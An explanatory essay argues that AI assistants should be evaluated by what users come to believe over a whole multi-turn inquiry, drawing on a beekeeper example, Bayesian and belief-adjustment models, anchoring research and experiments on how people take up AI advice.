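# Evaluating AI assistants by the outcome of a user's whole inquiry

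## Why the accuracy of single answers can miss the result of an inquiry

Many people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look into a question, which usually takes several exchanges. The user asks further questions based on the replies and stops when satisfied or out of time. Developers and researchers mostly grade assistants one reply at a time. This can mislead, because a user may get mostly correct replies and still end up wrong about what they wanted to know.

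Suppose a beekeeper loses most of her colonies over the winter and asks an assistant why. Parasitic mites killed them, but the assistant confidently blames pesticide from the neighbouring fields. She then asks which farm pesticides are most poisonous to bees, how far spray drifts, how long residues stay in beeswax, and how far from the fields she should move her hives. The assistant answers all four questions correctly. In spring she puts new colonies farther from the fields and does not treat them for mites.

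Suppose instead that the assistant names mites in its first reply. It then correctly explains how to count them, which treatments work and when to apply them, but its fifth reply gives the wrong year for the mite's arrival in her country. A grader who marks each reply separately gives this session 80%, the same as the pesticide session, because each has four correct replies out of five. But only the pesticide session leaves her wrong about the cause, with a new set of colonies at risk.

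A grader who checks each reply against a correct answer has no reason to mark down the four pesticide replies, because the user asked about pesticides and what the assistant told her about them was true. A grader who knew about the mites might mark them down for missing the point.

### Turns, sessions and outcomes

A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. A *session* is all the turns a user spends on one inquiry. Usage logs record times and clicks but not purposes, so researchers who use them have to guess where an inquiry begins and ends. *The New Shape of Search* (2026), a study of how people combine assistants with web search, warns that several replies in one logged session don't necessarily belong to a single dialogue or show that the user's question was answered.

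*Per-turn accuracy* is the share of an assistant's replies that are correct when a grader marks each one separately. The *trajectory* of a session is its sequence of beliefs, questions and answers. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn conversation, uses the word for the questions and replies alone. The user's beliefs matter here too, but a transcript does not contain them. *KnowSim* (2026) addresses this by having a program play the user. After each turn, the program labels how well the simulated user grasps each relevant piece of information, on a scale from "unaware" to "knows well".

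The *epistemic outcome* is what the user believes when the session ends, how confidently, and what they can then decide or work out. A beekeeper who has learned to count mites can check next year's hives, while one who has only read the answer "mites" cannot, even though both hold the same true belief. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a way to measure something close to this ability. People practise checking claims with an AI system, and researchers later test them on new claims without it. The protocol also calls for comparison groups, including one that practises without AI, because people may learn more from practising with a system than from not practising at all, yet less than from doing the work themselves.

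*Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2026) compares two agents that reach the same task outcome in the same support conversation, while the user's state of mind develops differently with each. Evaluators who score the outcome therefore still need to examine the path to find out why a session went wrong.

### Belief as a probability

It helps to put numbers on the beekeeper's beliefs. Before she asks, say she gives mites a 50% chance of being the cause, pesticide 30%, and everything else 20%. She trusts the assistant fairly well: she thinks it would name pesticide 90% of the time if pesticide were the cause, and 10% of the time if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, weights each possibility by how strongly it predicted what she has just read. The new probability of pesticide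 is

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%.

Mites fall from 50% to about 15%. Had the assistant named mites instead, the same degree of trust would have taken them to 90%.

She reasoned correctly from her own assumptions, but the reply was wrong. The four later answers are correct, but they should not change her estimate. A true statement about how far spray drifts is just as likely whether or not spray killed her bees, so it is no evidence about the cause and should leave her at 79%. If she instead treats each answer as weak evidence for pesticide, 1.5 times as likely if pesticide killed the bees as if something else did, her odds on pesticide would be multiplied by 1.5 four times, rising from about 3.9 to 1 to about 19.5 to 1. Four correct replies would then have raised her confidence in a false explanation from 79% to 95%.

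The rule is useful as a standard for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's view, so it can show when they have changed it too much or too little. The figures are invented, and people do not do this arithmetic in their heads.

### Training on single replies

Developers also judge replies one at a time when they train assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they ask people to choose between alternative replies to the same prompt, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Then they adjust the assistant so that replies the reward model scores highly become more likely. Each score, or *reward*, applies to one whole reply. The prompts come from a fixed collection, and nothing the assistant writes changes the next prompt.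 Even when the material is a conversation, Lambert notes, raters normally compare only replies to the final prompt.

Judging each reply on its own makes some good replies hard to recognise. The most useful answer to the beekeeper's opening question might have been to ask whether she had counted mites in the autumn. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) points out that a rater can hardly tell whether such a question is better than a direct answer without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does next. The essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* argues that judging replies this way makes models overeager to answer.

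Training methods have changed since the first chat assistants. Lambert describes large later stages of training that reward answers a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and notes that developers can treat a conversation as one long task. The leading companies do not publish their full methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of current training still scores each reply separately. Checking that the mathematics is right would also not show what a user came to believe.

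### Earlier attempts to score whole sessions

Search engine researchers met the same problem decades ago. Their usual test ran a fixed list of queries through a system and measured how many relevant documents came back, with no searcher involved. *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) examined whether gains on such tests carried over to real users. The researchers chose a ranking method that had beaten the baseline by 81% on earlier test topics and gave both systems to 24 searchers, half of them librarians and half graduate students. People found 18% more of what they were looking for with that method, but the difference was not statistically significant and came entirely from one of the six topics, a question about which countries import Cuban sugar.

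The paper's own follow-up weakens the case that laboratory tests mislead, though many later writers took this result as proof that they do. On the new topics, the better method's laboratory advantage shrank to about 18%, almost exactly what the searchers got. With 24 people and six topics, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of that size.

Hersh and colleagues ran their experiment within the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme in which research groups test systems on shared tasks. Its Interactive Track, which *A Re-classification of Information Seeking Tasks and Their Computational Solutions* (2019) dates to 1997–2002, scored a person and a search engine as a team. The Session Track followed in 2010 to study search over whole user sessions. In *Evaluating Retrieval over Sessions*, Carterette, Clough and colleagues report that from 2011 the organisers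 gave each system the record of a session (queries, results, clicks) and asked it to rank documents for the last query only. In 2014 the average score for the top ten results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, rose from 0.17 to 0.20 when systems could use the full logs. But the session was only an input to the test, and the judges still marked a single list of results. The judges were not the original searchers, and nobody asked whether those searchers had ended up better informed.

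Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, introduced HALIE, a framework that records everything a user and a system do during a task and scores the process and the user's experience as well as the final product. They collected 1,015 such records, using three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and one model from AI21 Labs, all long since replaced. In one task, 342 people answered multiple-choice questions, with a model's help on half of the questions. On nutrition questions, people did best with the model that was least accurate on its own, a small version of GPT-3.

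That reversal was not typical, and each subject had only six questions. Across all subjects, users of the strongest model got 69% of questions right, compared with 48% to 54% for users of the others. A result from the crossword task is more relevant to the beekeeper. Users rated the strongest model clearly the most helpful, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and they did worse with it on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help.

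A test with several turns may still not test a whole session. Li and colleagues distinguish *static* evaluation, where the conversation is fixed in advance, from *interactive* evaluation, where the next message depends on the model's last reply. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, is largely static. In a static test, the beekeeper's assistant would get the same second question whether it had blamed pesticide or mites.

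### What multiplying the error rates leaves out

The obvious way to estimate accuracy over a whole session is to multiply the accuracies of the individual turns. If each reply has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all five replies in a session are correct is 0.95^5, or about 77%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the general formula, (1 − ε)^N for N steps that each fail with probability ε, assuming that errors are independent and that the final answer is right if and only if every step is right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to calculate how long a task can get before the chance of completing it without error falls below one half. This happens at 14 steps with 95% accuracy per step and at 69 steps with 99%, so a small gain in accuracy allows a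 much longer task.

The beekeeper's sessions meet neither requirement. The formula gives the same probability, 0.05 × 0.95^4 or about 4%, to a session whose only error is at turn 1 and to one whose only error is at turn 5. It doesn't distinguish a mistake about the cause from a mistake about a date. If her belief about the cause depends only on turn 1 and she never revises it, she ends up right about the cause 95% of the time, well above the 77% chance that all five replies are correct. In the other 5% of sessions, she ends up wrong about the cause even if the replies at turns 2 to 5 are all correct.

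In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about tokens, the fragments of words from which a language model builds its text. They argue that a small share of tokens carries the consequential choices, and that after a wrong choice the rest of the text stays fluent and consistent with the mistake. Their model combines other people's findings, and they have not measured its error rates together on any one benchmark. Because the argument is about tokens rather than conversation turns, it makes the beekeeper's case somewhat more plausible but provides no numbers for it.

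The answers in an inquiry also aren't independent of one another. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. Their measure of turn accuracy counts an update as correct if the model adds properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that makes an error at turn 1 and then adds perfectly would score 80% over five turns and have the wrong total after every one of them. The four replies about pesticides are much like those later sums, which are correct steps from a wrong starting point. The comparison is limited, though, because an error at any turn makes the final total wrong, while the wrong date in the mite session doesn't affect anything the beekeeper needs.

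An early error in a conversation can affect later turns in three ways. A user who has been wrongly told that pesticide was the cause may judge whatever she reads next against that claim. She may also ask about drift and residues but never about mites, so she doesn't benefit from the assistant's accuracy on mites. Finally, the error stays in the assistant's context, the text of the conversation that the model receives with each new message. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models became more error-prone when their context contained their earlier mistakes.

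Studies differ in which of these routes they leave open. The HALIE quiz sent the model only the user's latest query, so an earlier mistake could affect a later reply only through the user. Remedies also differ in which routes they block. If the beekeeper opens a new chat, the assistant's context is empty, but she still believes pesticide was the cause, so her next question is still about spray.

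## What anchoring and primacy research predicts about a first answer

Psychologists studied how early information affects later judgement long before chatbots existed. In research on *anchoring*, they measure how far a value that people have just seen pulls their own estimates towards it. In research on order effects, they give people the same items in different orders. A *primacy effect* occurs when the earliest items count for more, and a *recency effect* when the latest do. Anchoring and primacy are the basis for expecting the first reply the beekeeper receives to dominate her session, but the experiments support that expectation only under some conditions.

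### The order of traits

Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read lists of character traits to college students and asked them to describe a person who had them. One group of 34 heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another group of 24 heard the same words in reverse order. Students who heard the good traits first mostly described an able person with some shortcomings, while those who heard "envious" first mostly described someone whose difficulties got in the way of their abilities. Many in the first group also took "impulsive" and "critical" as merits, whereas many in the second took them as faults.

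Asch concluded that the first words set a direction and that listeners fit the later words to it where they can, though sometimes they can't. In a second pair of lists, the dubious trait "evasive" came abruptly at the end of one list and at the beginning of the other, and the difference between the groups was less clear. Some students who heard "evasive" last treated it as minor or left it out, but for others it overturned their whole impression.

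The effect was also far from universal. When 24 new students heard the unfavourable order and then the favourable one, 14 said their impression had changed and 10 said it had not. Some of the 10 said they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds. In a further experiment, Asch split the six words between two imaginary people and then told 52 students that both halves described one person. 32 of the 52 had trouble forming an impression, compared with 9 of the 24 students who had heard all six words as one description. Yet 33 of the 52 said their final impression differed from both earlier ones.

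In 2018, Sullivan repeated part of Asch's work and found a small primacy effect. The study is one of three such attempts listed in FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an open-science catalogue of replications. The other two concern Asch's separate claim that the words "warm" and "cold" carry special weight.

Researchers who use a language model to play the user should not assume that it shows the same order effects as a person. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) gave similar lists to three models that have since been replaced (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and asked them to rate each job candidate from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both orders the same rating. When the ratings differed, all three models more often preferred the candidate whose bad traits came first, a recency effect.

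### Anchoring on a number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10, and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

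The starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from the result, which was lower for those who saw the ascending order.

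Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, provided a standard way to measure the effect. One group first estimates a set of quantities without any anchor. The researchers then take the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates and use them as the low and high anchors for other people. The *anchoring index* is

(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

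The anchoring index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates move as far apart as the anchors. Tversky and Kahneman did not choose their anchors by percentile, but dividing the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36, for their question about the United Nations.

Anchoring has held up much better than many findings of its age. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after a correction for weak results going unpublished. The effects varied greatly between studies, though, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting. They were smaller or absent when people had only been exposed to a number in passing. In a meta-analysis of 29 studies of numerical decisions in law, Bystranowski, Janik and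 colleagues found an effect of 0.58 standard deviations in the studies with a no-anchor control group.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested what makes the effect larger or smaller in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. Anchoring was stronger when people had something else to keep in mind and when the anchor was more extreme. It was weaker when people had less reason to think the anchor was informative and when they had help resisting it. A page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference. The same was true of incentives, so the beekeeper's strong interest in the right answer may not protect her from anchoring.

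Unlike a wheel of fortune, an assistant's reply usually carries information. The metastudy suggests that this should make the reply's influence stronger, and it also makes some of that influence reasonable. When the beekeeper's belief in pesticide rose from 30% to 79%, she was giving the reply exactly the weight that her trust in the assistant called for. Users' movement towards a first answer is therefore not enough to show a bias. A researcher would also have to show that users moved further than the answer warranted, or that the same answer counted for more because it came first.

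The beekeeper's question is also about a cause, not a quantity. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) describes an old experiment by Bruner and Potter that comes closer to her situation. About 90 people watched blurred pictures slowly come into focus. Some began when a picture was very blurred and others when it was only slightly blurred, but all of them stopped at the same degree of focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who began with a very blurred picture identified it, compared with over half of those who began with a slightly blurred one. Seeing the blurrier stages seems to have made people less accurate, because they formed wrong guesses and had trouble giving them up.

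### Why people stay near an anchor

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move towards a value they find plausible, and stop too soon. The psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed instead that the anchor changes what people recall. To decide whether the percentage is above or below 65, someone considers whether it might be about 65 and thinks of facts that would fit, such as how many African countries they can name. Those facts are then the easiest to remember when the person makes their own estimate.

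The evidence is mixed on whether anchoring works through adjustment. If people started at the anchor and adjusted away from it, their successive estimates should move in one direction. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence of this. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* defends a role for adjustment. Its participants gave an estimate before they saw an anchor, then changed it by 21% on average. The change grew with the anchor's distance and levelled off when the anchor was very far away. Weber and Röseler (2025) conclude that the anchoring effect is robust but its causes remain unclear.

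Selective recall is easier to apply to the beekeeper than insufficient adjustment. Once the assistant has named pesticide, she may remember the sprayer she saw in June more readily than the mites she saw on a few bees in September. Telling her to think harder would then help only if she thought about other causes. If the problem were insufficient adjustment, more effort of any kind might help.

### The answer before or after the evidence

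Most anchoring experiments present the anchor first, so they cannot test whether its position matters. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, varied the position in an experiment with 289 people, who estimated eight quantities such as the length of the Mississippi. Before estimating, one group saw the anchor and then some background information, while the other read the background first.

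Wu and colleagues credit their measure to Jacowitz and Kahneman, but it is a different one. They divide the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor. Someone who repeats the anchor scores 0, so a lower score means stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the background. People who saw the anchor first stayed closer to it, although the other group had seen it more recently.

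Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the situation of a user who gets an answer and then reads around it. In a second experiment, with 175 people, Wu and colleagues found that the position of the anchor mattered more when participants had to hold a six-digit number in memory than when they held two digits. The effect size reported for the first experiment, 0.52, is inconsistent with the reported averages and test statistic, which imply about 0.76 to 0.79. The discrepancy does not affect the direction of the result. However, the preregistration is available only on request, and a single experiment with deliberately implausible anchors is a weak basis for predictions about AI assistants.

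### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model of 1992 is an attempt to explain why order effects sometimes favour the first item and sometimes the last. A person's belief after the k-th item of evidence is

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k [s(x_k) − R].

S_k is the strength of the belief, from 0 to 1. s(x_k) is how strongly the person thinks item x_k supports the hypothesis, from −1 for decisive evidence against it to +1 for decisive evidence in favour. R is the point of comparison, which is 0 when people judge only whether each item counts for or against the hypothesis.

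The weight w_k is proportional to the person's current belief, S_(k−1), for evidence against the hypothesis, and to the remaining doubt, 1 − S_(k−1), for evidence in favour. Hogarth and Einhorn called this a contrast effect. As Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) summarise it in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, a strong belief loses more to negative information and gains less from positive information than a weak one does.

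Take someone who is fully sensitive to evidence, so that the weights equal these quantities, and who starts at 0.5. She reads an item worth +0.6 and then one worth −0.6:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80, then 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32.

In the reverse order:

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20, then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68.

She ends up on the side of 0.5 supported by whichever of the two items she read last. Under Bayes' rule, two items of equal and opposite strength would cancel and return her to 0.5 in either order.

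The model predicts no recency effect when all the evidence points the same way. A positive item worth +0.6 removes 60% of the remaining doubt, and one worth +0.3 removes 30%. Starting from 0.5, the remaining doubt is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14 whichever item comes first, so the belief is 0.86. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), which applied an earlier version of the model to auditors, makes the same prediction. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the items conflicted, and more of it when they were further apart. Training meant to help people understand the task did not remove the effect.

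All of this assumes that people revise their belief after every item. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes the usual experiment, in which participants state a probability after each item. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy when people read a short series of simple items and give a single judgement at the end. People then anchor on the first item and make one adjustment for all the rest. Asch's students fit that case, since they heard six adjectives before describing anyone. A long series should also favour primacy, because people tire and pay less attention to later items.

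A chat session has features of both cases. Nobody asks the beekeeper for a probability after each reply, but she has to decide what to ask next, which is hard to do without some current view of the cause. Each reply is also much more complex than an adjective, and Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to work through complex items one at a time even when they report only at the end. A short session in which the user reads each reply carefully therefore mostly resembles the step-by-step case, where the model predicts recency. A twenty-turn session late at night, or one the user skims to the end, would be closer to the conditions for primacy.

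### When people misread contrary evidence

The economists Rabin and Schrag built a model in which people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but sometimes mistake contrary evidence for support. They cite an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper in which 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty judged studies of whether it deters crime. Afterwards the supporters said they were more in favour and the opponents more against. In a similar study by Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear technology read about two accidents or near-accidents. After reading, 54% of supporters became more favourable and 45% of opponents became less favourable. Rabin and Schrag acknowledge that later work on the death penalty experiment was more mixed.

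They also consider it reasonable to interpret unclear evidence in light of what one already believes, but a mistake to count that interpretation as further evidence for the belief. The beekeeper would make this mistake if she let the four correct replies about pesticides raise her confidence that pesticides were the cause.

In the model, one of two hypotheses is true, and a person receives a series of signals. Each signal points to the truth with probability θ, which is more than one half. The person correctly reads signals that agree with their current belief, but misreads a contrary signal as support with probability q, without realizing it.

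Suppose she currently favours the wrong hypothesis. She perceives support for it if the signal really is misleading, which has probability 1 − θ, or if the signal is correct and she misreads it, which has probability qθ. Her belief tends to move further from the truth if these add up to more than one half:

1 − θ + qθ > 1/2, which rearranges to q > 1 − 1/(2θ).

With signals that are 60% accurate, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.2, or 1/6. Someone who misreads more than one in six contrary signals will, on average, grow more confident in the error as she reads more. The threshold rises with the accuracy of the signals, reaching 1/3 when they are 75% accurate.

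Below the threshold, a person who receives enough signals always reaches the truth. Above it, chance can leave them certain of the wrong hypothesis. Rabin and Schrag's percentages below give the probability of that error for someone who receives an unlimited number of signals that are 60% accurate.

| Chance of misreading a contrary signal (q) | Undecided at the start | 60% sure of the wrong hypothesis at the start |
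|---|---|---|
| 1/6 or less | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 18% | 32% |
| 0.33 | 26% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 89% |

Even a slight lean toward the wrong answer makes a large difference, and the beekeeper has a stronger one. Each 60% signal multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so three signals move an undecided person to about 77%, close to her 79%. If she starts with a three-signal lead for pesticide and has a q of 0.25, the same formula gives a 55% chance that she ends up certain of pesticide.

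But sessions are limited. Suppose each of her four remaining replies did contain a 60% signal about the cause. To get back to even odds by the end, she would need the first three to point away from pesticide and to read all three correctly. The probability of this is 0.6³, or 22%, if she never misreads anything, and (0.6 × 0.75)³, or 9%, if she misreads each of these replies with probability q = 0.25. So a confident early error would usually survive a short session of weak evidence, even with an unbiased reader.

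Rabin and Schrag tried a range of values for q but did not estimate it from data, so how large it is for real people is an open question. They also kept q constant, although they thought it would probably rise with the strength of the belief. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues tested a similar mechanism in an experiment on financial advice (*Learning and Confirmation Bias*, 2018). Almost two thirds of participants made choices that fit a model in which people have limited memory and use unclear signals to confirm what they already think. In that model, confirmation bias reinforces a client's first impression of an adviser.

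### Different predictions for a research session

Suppose the beekeeper reads two equally strong replies, one pointing to pesticide and one pointing to mites. In the step-by-step version of the belief-adjustment model, she leans towards whichever she read last. In Rabin and Schrag's model, she is more likely to lean towards the first, because she may misread the second. Researchers could test the two predictions by moving a wrong reply from the beginning of a fixed transcript to the end and asking readers what they believe. Wu and colleagues' result suggests that the wrong reply would have more influence at the beginning, but their participants were estimating numbers.

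The models also disagree about a user who has just changed her mind. In the worked example, one contrary item took the belief from 0.80 to 0.32, well past where it began. Rabin and Schrag expect people who have recently switched to be too cautious about their new view, because they misread some of the evidence for it while they still held the old one. After a late reply about mites, then, the beekeeper would either overreact or not react enough. (An explicit retraction raises a further problem, the continued influence effect, in which people go on reasoning from information they know to be withdrawn.)

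The clarity of the evidence should also matter. A pile of dead bees outside a hive is easy to misread because it has several possible explanations. A count of mites per hundred bees is harder to misread as support for pesticide, so q, the chance of misreading, should be small, and the contrast effect would make such a count weaken a confident belief especially strongly. Under both models, then, replies should work better if they send the user to collect an unambiguous observation.

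Asking users for a probability after every turn could weaken the effect of the first answer that researchers want to measure. It puts users in the step-by-step case, where the belief-adjustment model predicts recency, even if they would otherwise have waited until the end to judge. A comparison group that states its belief only once would show whether this happens.

These predictions all depend on the user seeing some contrary evidence. Asch read every student the whole list, and in both models the next item arrives regardless of what the person believes. The beekeeper, however, has to ask for her next item. People testing a hypothesis often look for what should be true if it is correct, which psychologists call a positive test strategy. If she asks only about pesticides, even the belief-adjustment model, which tends to predict recency effects, predicts that she will keep believing the first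 thing she read.

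## How people respond when an AI system gives the first answer

Anchoring experiments suggest that a wrong answer misleads people more when they read it before looking at the evidence. Researchers have tested this with AI advice by varying when the advice arrives, how confident it sounds and whether it is right. In nearly all of these tests, participants got fixed advice on separate questions and could not reply to it.

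### Judging before or after the advice

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, compared making a judgment before seeing AI advice with seeing the advice first, in an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read short classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a student rarely speaks up but takes notes and finishes the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on students at random. A panel of experts preferred an answer that did not count silence alone as evidence of a lack of engagement.

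A third of the trainees chose an answer, then read the AI recommendation, then gave a final answer. Another third read the recommendation first, answered, and could then change their answer. The rest worked without AI. Each trainee with AI got six good recommendations and six misleading ones, which Yan had drafted with GPT-4 and then edited.

When the AI's recommendation was misleading, trainees who had judged first gave fully correct final answers 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who had read the advice first. The odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who judged first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). They copied the bad advice in full 26% of the time, compared with 47% for those who read it first. Trainees who judged first did about as well as the group without AI, while those who read the bad advice first did worse.

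The trainees who judged first went straight from the advice to their final answer, whereas the others answered once and reread the scenario in between. So the advice had less influence on the trainees who had read it more recently, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment with numerical estimates. The trainees who read bad advice first made more mistakes, but both groups were about equally confident when they were wrong (63% and 65%).

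Forming an answer before seeing advice may protect people from bad advice by giving them something to compare it with. It may also entrench mistakes, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. When the recommendation was good, trainees who judged first answered correctly 65.2% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the others. After adjustment for earlier performance, the odds ratio was 0.82, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.13. This range is compatible with either no reduction or a substantial reduction in the odds of a correct answer.

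Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found clearer signs of both protection and entrenchment. In one of their three experiments, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a face recognition system that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, the advice appeared with the photographs. In another, people decided first and saw the advice only if it contradicted them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these two conditions.

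The reported percentages imply that people who judged first and were wrong changed their answer about 59% of the time after seeing correct advice. Those who were right changed it only 16% of the time after seeing wrong advice. People who judged first were therefore fairly good at telling good advice from bad, but they still kept about four in ten of their wrong answers after seeing correct advice.

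The protection also had a gap, because in 26% of the cases where the system was wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. As a result, 2.8% of all final answers agreed with a wrong prediction, compared with 2.1% when the advice was there from the start. Judging first would help the beekeeper because she initially thinks mites are the most likely cause, but the assistant would agree with someone who already suspected pesticide.

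Another of these experiments is closer to how people use chatbots, which is mostly by choice. Its 80 participants could press a key to see the advice, and did so on 27% of trials. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy (odds ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.05). People followed advice more readily when they had asked for it, presumably because they were unsure, and this cancelled out the benefit of not seeing wrong advice on the other trials. In the remaining experiment, 77 people always saw the advice and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They did worse when they asked for the score, mainly because they then rejected correct advice.

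AI advice also influences experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate from tissue images and then a second one with AI advice. On average, they gave the AI's figure about half the weight in their second estimate. The advice influenced them whether it would have improved their first estimate or made it worse.

Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, evaluated a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge separately, and the person never sees the AI's advice. If they disagree, a second person decides. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all 10 datasets tested, which included medical diagnosis and misinformation detection. Berger attributes the result to people not being able to tell correct from incorrect AI advice well enough. However, someone alone with a chatbot can't use this method, because it requires a second person.

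### Errors that remain after the advice stops

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI helped some of them. It was wrong about every image with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right about all the others. Participants could tell the correct answer by looking at the image, and those who worked without the AI rarely made a mistake.

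In the first experiment (169 students), participants with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical images, compared with 0.7 for those without it, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. The second experiment (199 people) and the third (197) each had two phases. The table gives the error rates on the critical images.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
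| Second: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its particular mistake after they no longer had the AI. They also leaned toward its error on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the second experiment, they sorted an average of 2.9 of five such images in the direction of the error, compared with 2.2 for people who had not used the AI, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. In the third, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations.

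Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have learned a new rule from the AI, or may have stopped looking carefully and been slow to start again. The results do not show which explanation is right. They also do not show how long the errors last, because the second phase was part of the same experiment.

Vicente and Matute expected practice without the AI to protect people from its errors, but it did not (last row of the table). This seems to conflict with Yan's result, perhaps because Yan's trainees judged the same scenario that the advice was about, while Vicente and Matute's participants practised on other images and then saw each new image together with the advice. Judging first may protect people only on the question they have judged. If so, the beekeeper would have to form her own view before asking the AI each important question, and her experience with bees would not be enough.

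### Confident and conversational wording

Users often have little except how an answer sounds to judge it by. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent only one prompt, from a prepared list, and got false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who got a version with more conversational wording found the false information more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to those people having less of a sense that they were dealing with a machine that lacks human judgement.

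The experiment also tested ways to encourage checking. Some people saw a warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the information, some could click it if they wanted, and some had no such option. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that only those who clicked trusted the system less, and that nearly half of the people who had the option used it. Where the check was optional, those who clicked may have been more doubtful to begin with. The article does not give the size of these effects.

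Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how people respond when an AI system expresses doubt. In their preregistered experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers adapted from a 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot, and half of those answers were wrong. In two of the groups, some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones began with an expression of doubt.

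| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI answers without doubt | 81% | 64% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but…" | 75% | 73% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but…" | 78% | 68% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and answered more accurately. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. People without AI did best because they had to look for information themselves and did not have a source that was wrong half the time. With a more accurate assistant, the same expressions of doubt would more often turn people away from a correct answer.

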